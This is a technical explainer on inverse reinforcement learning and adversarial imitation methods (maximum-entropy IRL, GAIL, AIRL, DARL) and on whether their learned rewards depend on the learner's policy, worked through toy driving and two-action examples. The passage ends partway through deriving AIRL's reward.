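# Whether learned reward functions depend on the policy being trained

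## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Specifying the reward is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a robot that has to push a peg into a hole, guided by camera images, needs a fairly intricate reward. IRL instead starts from demonstrations by an expert, who may be a person or an already trained program, and looks for a reward that explains them.

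How accurate a learned reward must be depends on its use. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that someone who only wants to copy the expert can use a reward that misstates the expert's intentions, provided the copy is good, but someone who wants to learn those intentions or reuse the reward in another environment needs a reward that captures them correctly. Most methods also train a policy on the reward while they are still learning it. The learned reward may describe the expert's goal, or it may be an artefact of that policy or of something else in the procedure.

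### A driver at a junction

A driver heading home reaches a junction. The left turn leads to a bridge and the right turn to a tunnel, and both routes lead home. The junction, bridge, tunnel and home are *states*, and the turns are *actions*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next; here the left turn leads to the bridge with probability 1. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The reward r(s,a) is 0 for either turn, −1 for driving over the bridge and −2 for driving through the tunnel, which is slower.

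The *return* of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. The trip home is short enough that we can set γ = 1, so the return is −1 by the bridge and −2 by the tunnel. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, a discount and a starting state.

The *occupancy* ρ_π(s,a) is how often the policy π visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. A driver who takes the bridge on seven trips in ten has an occupancy of 0.7 on the bridge. The expected return is the sum over all states and actions of ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a), so we can score a policy knowing only its occupancy and the reward.

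### Optimal behaviour with some randomness in it

Real drivers sometimes use the tunnel, although a driver who maximised return never would. A theory that gives the tunnel probability zero cannot explain those trips. Entropy-regularised control allows for them by rewarding randomness. At every step, it adds to the reward the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is greatest when all actions are equally likely. This bonus is multiplied by a weight called the temperature, which is 1 from here on.

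The best policy for this objective has a compact form, which Gleave and Toyer derive in full:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

π(a|s) = exp A(s,a)

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states the action may lead to. The soft Q-function, Q, is the worth of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. The soft value, V, is the worth of being in the state. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values, which is a smoothed version of the maximum used in ordinary control. The advantage, A, is Q minus V. The last line shows that the advantage is the logarithm of the policy, so each can be computed from the other.

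At the junction, Q is −1 for the left turn and −2 for the right. The soft value is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about −0.69, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31. Their exponentials are 0.73 and 0.27, so an optimal driver of this kind turns left and takes the bridge on about 73% of trips.

### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that any given policy is optimal under many different reward functions. They chose among these heuristically, preferring those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

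Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a probability model in the heuristic's place. When the dynamics have no randomness, the model gives a trajectory τ (one complete trip, for instance) the probability

P(τ|θ) = exp R_θ(τ) / Z(θ)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward, R_θ(τ) is the return of the trajectory under that reward, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp R_θ over all possible trajectories. Trips with equal returns are equally likely, and better trips are exponentially more likely. To learn the reward, one picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

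The slope of this likelihood shows where the policy comes in. The logarithm of P(τ|θ) is R_θ(τ) − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the average of ∇R_θ over trajectories drawn from the model itself, and those are the trajectories of the policy that is optimal for the current reward, π_θ. So

gradient = (average of ∇R_θ over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇R_θ over π_θ's trajectories).

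If the reward is a table with one entry per state-action pair, the gradient for each entry is ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_πθ(s,a), the expert's occupancy minus the policy's. Each update therefore raises the reward for pairs the expert visits more often than the policy does, and lowers it for pairs the policy visits more often.

Suppose the recorded driver took the bridge on 73% of trips, and the fit starts with a reward of 0 for both roads. The optimal policy for that reward splits its trips evenly, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 for the bridge reward and −0.23 for the tunnel reward. The two rewards move apart until they differ by about 1. The policy then also takes the bridge on 73% of trips, and the gradient is 0.

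Each step changes the reward, and the next step needs the behaviour that is optimal for the new reward, so IRL has a policy inside the loop. Ziebart and colleagues could compute that behaviour exactly, by sweeping backwards and forwards over a map of Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments. Nobody can compute it exactly in large problems with unknown dynamics. Solving the control problem afresh after each change to the reward would, according to Gleave and Toyer, take an extremely large amount of computation, so a method called guided cost learning trains the policy for only a few steps each time. It then reweights the policy's trajectories to correct for the difference between that policy's behaviour and π_θ's.

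*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that such shortcuts make the estimate of Z depend on the policy that supplied the samples. In the exact method, the only policy in the formula is π_θ, which the reward and dynamics fully determine. The approximate method adds a second policy, the learner's, which has its own training history. Correct reweighting removes the learner's influence on the estimate if there are enough samples and the learner has some chance of trying every trajectory that matters. With few samples, or a learner that has stopped exploring, some of that influence can remain.

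The formula for P(τ|θ) can give wrong predictions when the dynamics are random. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a goal by a safe path or gamble on a shortcut that ends half the time in a state with a reward of −100. Multiplying the transition probabilities into the formula lowers the unnormalised log-probability of the successful shortcut by only log 2, so the model can predict the gamble even though the safe path always has the higher expected return. Maximum *causal* entropy fixes this by counting only the randomness of the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. It leads to the soft Q-function above and, with enough demonstrations, to the same gradient.

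The approach predicted behaviour well from the start. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and tested it on 7,403 unseen trips. Its most likely route overlapped with the true one over 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed the fastest route and 77.7 per cent for the best competing IRL model. But this test measures how well a reward predicts the same drivers in the same city, so a reward that predicted their turns correctly but misrepresented their reasons would score just as highly.

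### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Such rewards always exist. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal for an agent that only maximises return. Entropy regularisation rules out this reward, because the optimal driver would then choose each road at the junction half the time, and the recorded driver did not. It also determines the scale of the reward, because doubling all rewards makes the entropy-regularised driver take the best route more often, even though the best route stays the same.

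The ambiguity that remains is larger than either. Take any policy π_E, pick any function V of the state whatever, and define

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Substituting this reward into the soft equations gives V as the soft value and π_E as the optimal policy. V can assign any number to each state, and each choice of V gives a different reward with the same optimal policy. More data cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the construction already assumes complete knowledge of π_E. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from the same observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

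The maximum-entropy principle settles which policy explains the expert's demonstrations but not which reward explains that policy, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) state explicitly in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among the policies that match the expert's statistics, it selects the most random one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the principle this way, with the reward as a by-product of the matching.

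The freedom in V has an older name, *potential shaping*. Choose a function Φ of the state, the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. Two lines show that the addition cancels. Over a trajectory of T steps the added terms sum to

Σ_t γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

and in the soft equations

Q becomes Q − Φ(s), V becomes V − Φ(s), so A = Q − V stays as it was.

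In the sum, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the potential of the starting state, which the policy cannot influence, and a final term that shrinks toward zero with discounting (or is zero if the episode ends in a state of zero potential). For example, a driver who earns a bonus for every mile nearer home and pays it back for every mile further away gains nothing by driving in circles.

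Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for ordinary optimal policies in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling may change which policies are optimal. If the environment is known, further changes are harmless, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise all the harmless changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

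All of this assumes that the model of the expert is correct. IRL has to assume some relation between what people want and what they do, and any error in that assumption carries over into the inferred reward. Skalse argues that any simple relation will be wrong to some degree for humans.

### Four ties

A learned reward can depend in several senses on the policy being trained, and a method may show dependence in one sense but not another. It helps to test for each separately.

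A reward has a *tie to the learner's current policy* if swapping the learner, partway through training, for one with a different policy would change the reward the method gives for the same action in the same state. The entropy bonus has this tie. For each action, an entropy-regularised learner receives r(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the bonus for a left turn is 0.69 if the learner turns left half the time and 0.11 if it does so 90% of the time, while r stays the same. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards the learner for behaviour that a classifier mistakes for the expert's, the learned reward itself depends on the learner's policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is designed to remove that dependence.

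Any reward inferred from demonstrations depends on the demonstrator somehow, so the *tie to the expert's policy* needs a narrower definition. Here it means that the inferred reward changes when the expert pursues the same goal in a different way. For example, two neighbours both want to be home soon, in a town where the bridge and the tunnel are equally fast. One always takes the bridge out of habit, and the other always takes the tunnel. A maximum-entropy model assumes that equally rewarded routes are taken equally often, so fitting it to each neighbour assigns a higher reward to the route that neighbour takes. This produces two different rewards for one goal. The extreme case is the formula above with V = 0, where the reward is log π_E(a|s) and describes the expert's behaviour without separately representing the goal.

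We can test for a *tie to the training algorithm* by keeping the demonstrations, the environment and the form of the reward fixed, changing the optimiser, the random seed, the starting values or the number of policy steps per reward step, and comparing the finished rewards. The junction example has a small tie of this sort. The gradients on the two roads are equal and opposite, so the sum of the two rewards never changes during the fit. If both rewards start at 0, they end near 0.5 for the bridge and −0.5 for the tunnel. If they start at −3 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel, they end near −1 and −2. Both results give the same policy and differ only by shaping. Any table of state-action rewards fitted by plain gradient steps also keeps the shaping in its starting values, because shaping shifts the expert's and the policy's expected returns by the same amount, so the gradient has no component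 in that direction.

The last tie is the *tie to the states visited*, which is tested by changing which states the demonstrations and the learner pass through and looking at the reward in other states. Suppose the example also has a ferry, as quick as the bridge, that the expert happened not to take on any recorded trip. Whenever the policy tries the ferry, the ferry's reward falls, because the gradient there is zero minus a positive number. The reward keeps falling for as long as the policy keeps taking the ferry. If rewards are stored in a table, a road that neither the expert nor the policy ever takes keeps its starting reward. If a neural network computes them, that road gets whatever reward the network extrapolates.

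Szot and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to reach the centre of a square and the reward is learned from four demonstrations. A useful reward would rise towards the centre from every side, but the maximum-entropy reward is high only near the four demonstrated paths, so it gives very little guidance to a new policy that starts elsewhere. Their own method calculates how a change in the reward would alter the policy's next training step, then adjusts the reward so that the updated policy matches the expert better. In their harder generalisation tests, it more than doubles the success rate of the baselines. However, the learned reward now depends on the details of one particular policy update, so making it depend less on the states visited may make it depend more on the training algorithm.

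Dependence on the *dynamics* is separate from the four ties, which concern what went into the reward. A reward with none of those ties can still fail when the dynamics change. For example, a designer could write a shaped reward by hand, using a potential of 5 for the bridge and 0 for every other state, and store it as a table of states and actions. The table gives 5 for turning left, 0 for turning right, −6 for crossing the bridge and −2 for the tunnel. No learner, expert or training run is involved. Roadworks then swap the two turns, so that left leads to the tunnel and right to the bridge.

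| Turn | Leads to | True return | Return under the stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, before the roadworks | Bridge | −1 | −1 |
| Right, before the roadworks | Tunnel | −2 | −2 |
| Left, after the roadworks | Tunnel | −2 | 3 |
| Right, after the roadworks | Bridge | −1 | −6 |

The table works perfectly before the change, but afterwards it favours the slower road by a wide margin, because the entry for the left turn still includes the potential of the place where that turn used to lead. Fu and colleagues make this argument in general form, and this is why they seek "disentangled" rewards, which give the right policy under every dynamics in some set.

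### The retraining test

The most direct experiment on a learned reward is the retraining test, which removes everything that surrounded the reward during training. The experimenter freezes the reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward. The experimenter must therefore know the true reward, which in practice means using simulated tasks. Fu and colleagues trained an expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the IRL algorithm, and then optimised the learned reward in an environment with altered dynamics.

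Imitation experiments usually report the performance of the policy that was trained alongside the learned reward. That policy can perform very well even when the reward is useless for training any other policy, for instance when the reward only corrected the first policy's mistakes as they arose.

A pass in the original environment shows that the reward works without the policy it was trained alongside, but not whether it depends on the expert or the environment's dynamics. For example, log π_E(a|s) passes because π_E is itself the entropy-regularised policy for that reward, even though the reward is defined entirely by the expert's policy. The hand-written table for the junction also passes until the roadworks begin. Testing for these dependences requires a second run with changed dynamics or new starting points. A failure is ambiguous too, because reinforcement learning from scratch sometimes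 fails even on good rewards. The only way to tell whether the reward is at fault is to train another policy with the same algorithm on the true reward and compare the two scores.

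## Rewards taken from a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* as a way to skip reward learning. They observed that people who use IRL often only want a policy that acts like the expert, so GAIL trains that policy directly. Training still needs a reward signal, which GAIL takes from a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Since the discriminator's output serves as the reward during training, we can freeze the discriminator afterwards and apply the retraining test to it like any other learned reward.

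### How GAIL works

Ho and Ermon treat IRL as a game. One player chooses a reward under which the expert outscores other policies, and pays a penalty that depends on the reward chosen. The other player chooses the best entropy-regularised policy for that reward. Ho and Ermon proved that the resulting policy minimises

distance(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy. The penalty on rewards determines which distance between occupancies appears in the formula, so each choice of penalty gives a different imitation algorithm.

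With no penalty, the learner's occupancy matches the expert's exactly. But demonstrations cover only a few of the state-action pairs in a large environment, and exact matching would stop the learner from ever visiting the rest. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that turns the distance into the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which (up to a constant) measures how well the best possible classifier can tell two sets of data apart. To estimate it, one trains a classifier D to maximise

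E_{ρ_E}[log D(s,a)] + E_{ρ_π}[log(1 − D(s,a))].

Here D(s,a) is the estimated probability that the state-action pair (s,a) came from the expert. In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is the probability that it came from the learner, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.

Each round of training starts by running the current policy to collect trajectories. A gradient step then improves the discriminator on these trajectories and the demonstrations. Finally, a reinforcement learning step raises the policy's expected reward, where the reward is −log(1 − D(s,a)). The next round begins with the new policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the learner's goal as fooling the discriminator.

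This works very well for imitation. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert's performance with every amount of demonstration data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action from the state, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But these scores are for the policy trained alongside the discriminator, not for one retrained on the frozen discriminator's output.

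### What the best discriminator computes

We can work out the ideal discriminator one state-action pair at a time. A pair contributes

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

to the classifier's objective. The slope with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), which is zero when

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The odds D*/(1 − D*) are then ρ_E/ρ_π, so the log-odds are log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

Researchers have built several rewards from the same discriminator. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared GAIL's original form with the log-odds, with log D and with a fourth form that did much worse. The first three look like this when the discriminator is ideal:

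| Reward | In terms of occupancies | Value once the learner matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π) | 0.693 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | log(ρ_E/ρ_π) | 0 |
| log D | −log(1 + ρ_π/ρ_E) | −0.693 |

Across more than 500,000 training runs, Orsini and colleagues found that the log-odds reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, and −log(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from people. The sign of the reward matters when episodes vary in length, because a reward that is always positive favours longer episodes (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018). All three forms increase with ρ_E/ρ_π, the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's, so they all depend on the policy being trained.

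The occupancy of a pair is the occupancy of the state times the probability of the action, so the log-odds split into two parts:

log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)) + log(π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)).

The ratio depends on the learner's current policy through both the states it visits and the actions it picks there. A bigger network or more data would not remove this dependence, since both only bring the discriminator closer to the ratio.

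When the learner matches the expert, ρ_π equals ρ_E and the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair that either visits, as *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes. The reward is then the same for every such pair, so freezing it at this point preserves no information about the task.

In GAIL, the reward is itself a comparison between the expert's occupancy and the policy's, so once the two match, it no longer favors one action over another. Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this problem because it uses the gap between the occupancies only to update the reward, so the learned reward remains when the gap closes.

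### One state and two actions

Suppose there is a single state with two actions, and the expert plays A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The log-odds reward is log(0.8/π(A)) for A and log(0.2/π(B)) for B. We compute this reward for three different learners, freeze each version, and train a new policy on it. The entropy bonus in the last column has a temperature of 1.

| Learner when the reward was frozen | Reward for A | Reward for B | New policy without entropy bonus | New policy with entropy bonus |
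|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.470 | −0.916 | Always A | A 80%, B 20% |
| A 95%, B 5% | −0.172 | 1.386 | Always B | A 17%, B 83% |
| A 80%, B 20% | 0 | 0 | Any policy is optimal | A 50%, B 50% |

In the second row, the most damaging case, the expert prefers A but the reward favours B by a wide margin. This reward suits the learner it was computed against, which plays A too often. A new learner trained on this reward has not made that mistake, so it ends up with almost the reverse of the expert's behaviour.

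In the first row, the new policy matches the expert's probabilities exactly. With an entropy bonus, it plays each action in proportion to π_E(a)/π(a), and dividing by a uniform policy doesn't change the proportions. This result depends on the old learner having been uniform and on the form of the reward. With GAIL's −log(1 − D), the same discriminator gives a new policy that plays A 65% of the time.

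We could instead use the entropy bonus in the original training, while the discriminator is still learning. Ho and Ermon's proof relies on the final reward and policy forming a saddle point, where each is the best response to the other. A new learner with the same bonus should therefore recover the old learner's policy from the frozen reward. In the example, with a temperature of 1, the learner plays A two thirds of the time at the saddle point. The rewards there are 0.182 and −0.511. They differ by log 2, so a new learner trained on them also plays A two thirds of the time. This reward passes a kind of retraining test, but it reproduces the old learner's policy, which is more random than the expert's.

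Ho and Ermon gave the bonus a weight of 0.001 on one task, Reacher, and zero on all the others. At that weight, a reward difference of only 0.001 × log 4, or about 0.0014, is enough to make a learner play A four times as often as B. A neural network's ordinary errors could easily hide a difference that small.

### Throwing the reward away

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) argue in *f-IRL* that adversarial methods learn a non-stationary reward, one that keeps changing during training. They also argue that this reward cannot train a new policy from scratch after convergence, so users discard it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which used GAIL on agents that receive images and text, also calls the reward non-stationary, because it depends on a comparison with the current policy.

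The density ratio directly supports the first part of Ni and colleagues' argument. It supports the second part only for a learner that has matched the expert, because the reward still varies if the learner stops before then. That reward may be useful or misleading, as the first two rows of the example show.

Their experiments do not settle which is more common. They retrained policies on rewards from several IRL methods, but for GAIL they mainly tested the policy. When they moved that policy to a simulated ant with two disabled legs, it scored −29.9, against 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. This shows that the copied behaviour did not transfer, which is a different failure from a bad reward. They came closer to testing GAIL's reward in an exploration task where the demonstrations specified even coverage of a room, and the reward they extracted from the discriminator had the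 wrong shape to produce that coverage.

Ni and colleagues also overgeneralize. Their introduction lists AIRL among the methods whose rewards become useless, but their own comparison table lists it as recovering a stationary reward. The formula for GAIL's discriminator does not automatically apply to AIRL, because AIRL separates a reward term from the learner's action probabilities.

### Pausing the policy

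If the reward changes only because the learner's policy changes, it should settle once the policy is held fixed. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* using adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method related to GAIL whose discriminator judges pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk, stopped updating its policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, and kept training the discriminator. They then recorded the rewards that the fixed policy received over several independent runs.

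The range of the rewards still differed widely between the three stopping points, and the variance was smaller the longer the policy had trained. Diwan and colleagues explain this by the overlap between the learner's motions and the expert's. A discriminator is accurate on the two kinds of motion it has trained on and more or less arbitrary on others, and a better learner produces those other motions less often.

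This is good evidence that adversarial rewards are unstable, but weaker evidence that they depend on the learner's policy. When the policy is fixed, ρ_E/ρ_π is fixed too, so the ratio cannot explain any remaining change in the reward. Some of that change must come from the discriminator's training, and some may come from ordinary differences between runs of the policy. The comparison between stopping points involves different policies, but the discriminators had also trained for different lengths of time.

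A smaller experiment in the same work addresses the policy's role more directly. An agent has to follow an L-shaped maze to a goal, and Diwan and colleagues plot the reward for every move available from one fixed position at several points in training. The adversarial reward for the same moves changes as the policy changes, and the discriminator tends to give lower rewards to whatever the current policy does.

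They also tested how close a discriminator's output comes to the theoretical value of 1/2. After pausing the policy at 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, they retrained the discriminator to separate its motions from the expert's. Within 75 iterations the discriminator classified every motion correctly, and its output on the learner's motions fell to zero. So even after substantial training, the learner was far from matching the expert as the theory requires. This weakens the argument that the final reward must be flat, but the reward still depends heavily on how many updates the discriminator has had, since a few more can let it separate the two perfectly.

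NEAR instead learns its reward before any policy exists. It adds noise to the expert's motions and trains a network to measure how close a motion is to the original data. The results are roughly similar to AMP's. For walking, both have an average pose error of 0.51, but AMP does better with only one recorded motion to imitate (0.41 against 0.66 for a mummy-style walk). Each reward is independent of the learner, but NEAR switches between rewards learned at different noise levels according to the learner's progress, so the sequence of rewards depends partly on the learner.

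Diwan and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why adversarial methods do so well despite these faults. They suggest that the constantly changing inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming too good. The two-action example offers another partial explanation, since a reward that reverses when the learner overshoots helps that learner.

### Keeping a usable reward

*DrS* (2024) argues that a discriminator can remain informative after it converges. The discriminator learns from a buffer of positive examples and a buffer of negative ones, and its output, squashed between −1 and 1, is the reward. If non-optimal actions appear only among the negatives, their reward approaches −1. Optimal actions also appear among the positives, so their reward stays above −1, and a policy that always takes the highest-rewarded action reaches the goal.

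The argument requires that the positive data contain no inferior actions and that the negative data contain enough of them. An expert who plays B a fifth of the time does not meet the first condition. GAIL stops meeting the second as the learner improves, because the learner's newest data contain fewer and fewer of the mistakes the discriminator would have to recognise.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, start from the discriminator's failure to keep penalising old mistakes, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. A discriminator trained recently on near-expert behaviour may no longer recognise a beginner's. Forgetting makes the problem worse, but the density ratio shows that it isn't the whole cause. GAIL trains the discriminator to separate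 the expert from the current learner, so even a discriminator that never forgot anything would have no reason to keep penalising the first learner's behaviour.

To test for the problem, Luo and colleagues trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy from scratch on the true reward, kept its data from every stage of training, and scored all of it with each discriminator. Early discriminators were better than converged ones at recognising poor behaviour as non-expert. The converged ones gave poor behaviour *higher* rewards than good behaviour, so they would push a new policy starting from scratch in the wrong direction.

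DARL keeps the old discriminators and averages their rewards. It saves one every five iterations, or about 100 over a run of 500 iterations. The early ones can guide a policy that has just begun training, and the late ones can guide one that is nearly expert. DARL also passes states and actions through encoders that remove information about the next state, to reduce dependence on the dynamics.

Luo and colleagues measured the result by *reward consistency*. They trained a new policy on each frozen reward and counted how often the policy's scores under the learned reward and the true reward both rose or both fell after one update. The new environments differed from the original in gravity.

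| Task | GAIL | GAIL with a replay buffer | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

A replay buffer stores behaviour from all the earlier learners, so the discriminator continues to train on old mistakes. Adding the buffer helped on three of the four tasks but fell well short of DARL. Poor training does not explain GAIL's low scores, because in the original environments its own learner came within 3% of the expert's return or exceeded it on every task.

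DARL addresses dependence on the dynamics as well as the policy, so these figures reflect both corrections. Each method's consistency was also computed from policies trained on its own reward, so the methods were not tested identically. The runs with unchanged gravity better isolate the effect of averaging. In those runs, new policies trained on DARL's reward reached the expert's level on every task except Hopper, where switching off the penalty on next-state information worked better. On HalfCheetah, averaging without that penalty was enough in the original environment but failed completely when gravity changed. New policies trained on plain GAIL rewards did not reach the expert's level in either setting.

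So averaging can produce a usable reward, but it doesn't remove the learner from the formula. If the discriminators are ideal and the reward is the log-odds, the average over saved learners π₁, π₂, … is

log ρ_E − (average of log ρ_πₖ).

The reward now depends on an average over the whole training run rather than on one learner's occupancy. In the two-action example, suppose the saved learners played A 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The average rewards are 0.223 for A and −0.504 for B, so a new policy correctly favours A. If the learner had instead overshot, and the saved versions played A 50%, 95% and 80% of the time, the averages would be 0.099 for A and 0.157 for B, and the reward would favour the wrong action. DARL's form, −log(1 − D), gives the same ranking in both cases.

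A replay buffer would give the right result in this second case, because it averages the learners' behaviour before the discriminator compares it with the expert's. The three learners play A 75% of the time on average, which gives rewards of 0.065 for A and −0.223 for B. Averaging the rewards instead lets one learner that almost never played B dominate the result, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. The quality of an averaged reward therefore depends on the path the learner took towards the expert.

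## Taking the learner's policy out of the reward

With an ideal discriminator, GAIL's log-odds reward is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), so a frozen copy of the reward still depends on the learner's policy at the time of freezing. But the learner's part of this ratio doesn't have to be estimated, because we can look up the probability the policy gives to any action. If we put that probability into the discriminator's formula, only the expert's part is left to learn. The idea came from an attempt to run maximum-entropy IRL on real robots.

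### Guided cost learning

Maximum-entropy IRL needs Z, the sum of exp R_θ over all possible trajectories. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from trajectories that the learner had produced:

Z ≈ average of exp R_θ(τ) / q(τ)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the learner produces the trajectory τ, and dividing by it corrects for the learner producing some trajectories more often than others. Suppose the current rewards at the junction are −1 for the bridge and −2 for the tunnel, so Z is about 0.50, and the learner takes the bridge on 95% of trips. Each bridge trip then contributes 0.39 to the average and each tunnel trip 2.71, which gives 0.50 over many trips. But in a sample of 20 trips, there is a 36% chance that the learner never takes the tunnel, which would make the estimate 0.39.

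The remedy is to keep training the learner on the current reward with an entropy bonus. Its trajectory probabilities then approach exp(R_θ(τ))/Z, so every trajectory contributes the same amount. Finn, Levine and Abbeel also added the demonstrations to the sample, because without them the objective often became unbounded on small batches.

They tried the method on a PR2 robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person moved the robot's arm by hand. The tasks were placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another. They then moved the target and compared a new policy trained on the frozen reward with a policy trained while the reward kept updating. Both policies placed the plate every time. At pouring, the policy trained on the frozen reward succeeded 34% of the time, and the policy trained with the updating reward succeeded 84.7% of the time.

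Finn, Levine and Abbeel concluded that on complex tasks the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally, but that one can still keep the policy and discard the reward. The gap does not measure only the reward's dependence on the learner, because the co-trained reward had also received data from the new cup positions.

### Writing the learner's probability into the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a particular discriminator. It judges whole trajectories:

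D(τ) = p_θ(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + q(τ)), where p_θ(τ) = exp R_θ(τ) / Z.

The experimenter supplies q(τ), so training adjusts only R_θ and Z. The ideal output is still p_E/(p_E + q), where p_E(τ) is the expert's probability of producing τ. The formula gives this output only if p_θ equals p_E, so the best p_θ doesn't depend on the learner's policy.

At the junction, the expert takes the bridge on 73% of trips. For a bridge trip, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.73/(0.73 + 0.50), or 0.59, if the learner takes the bridge half the time, and 0.43 if the learner takes it 95% of the time. Solving for p_θ gives 0.73 in both cases. In a program, the change is to subtract log q(τ) from the input to the classifier's final sigmoid.

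Finn and colleagues proved the equivalence in three steps. First, the Z that minimises the classifier's loss is the sampling estimate of Z from guided cost learning. Second, with that Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward's parameters matches the one in guided cost learning. Third, a learner that maximises log D − log(1 − D) also maximises R_θ plus its own entropy.

The result also holds when the dynamics are random. In *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020) wrote both trajectory probabilities as products of action and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel. They then replaced exp R_θ with a trainable policy and proved that, for any learner, the best such policy produces the expert's trajectories. Their algorithm fits this policy by training the discriminator and uses it as the next learner,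 without reinforcement learning.

An algorithm can skip the reward in this way, which shows that an unrestricted reward adds little. The discriminator identifies the return of each whole trajectory up to a constant, which is the same information as the expert's policy. It does not determine how the return is divided among the steps, so any potential shaping of the reward remains possible. To be independent of the learner, the reward must also be flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Otherwise, the best approximation depends on which trajectories the learner supplies for comparison.

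In practice, whole trajectories make a poor training signal. Fu and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical test of this discriminator and found that it overfitted easily. With 50 demonstrations, a simulated ant trained with it scored 460.6, against 1358.7 for GAIL and 1537.9 for the expert. Long trajectories make the problem worse because the log-odds add up. If each step adds only 0.05 to the log-odds that a trajectory came from the expert, the total after 1,000 steps is 50. The discriminator's probability is then almost exactly 1, which gives the learner little information about which steps to change.

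### One step at a time

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid this by judging one state-action pair at a time:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The function f is what the discriminator learns, and π(a|s) is the learner's known probability. Each round runs as in GAIL, and the learner trains on the log-odds reward, log D − log(1 − D). We can simplify that reward using the formula for D:

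log D = f − log(exp f + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp f + π)

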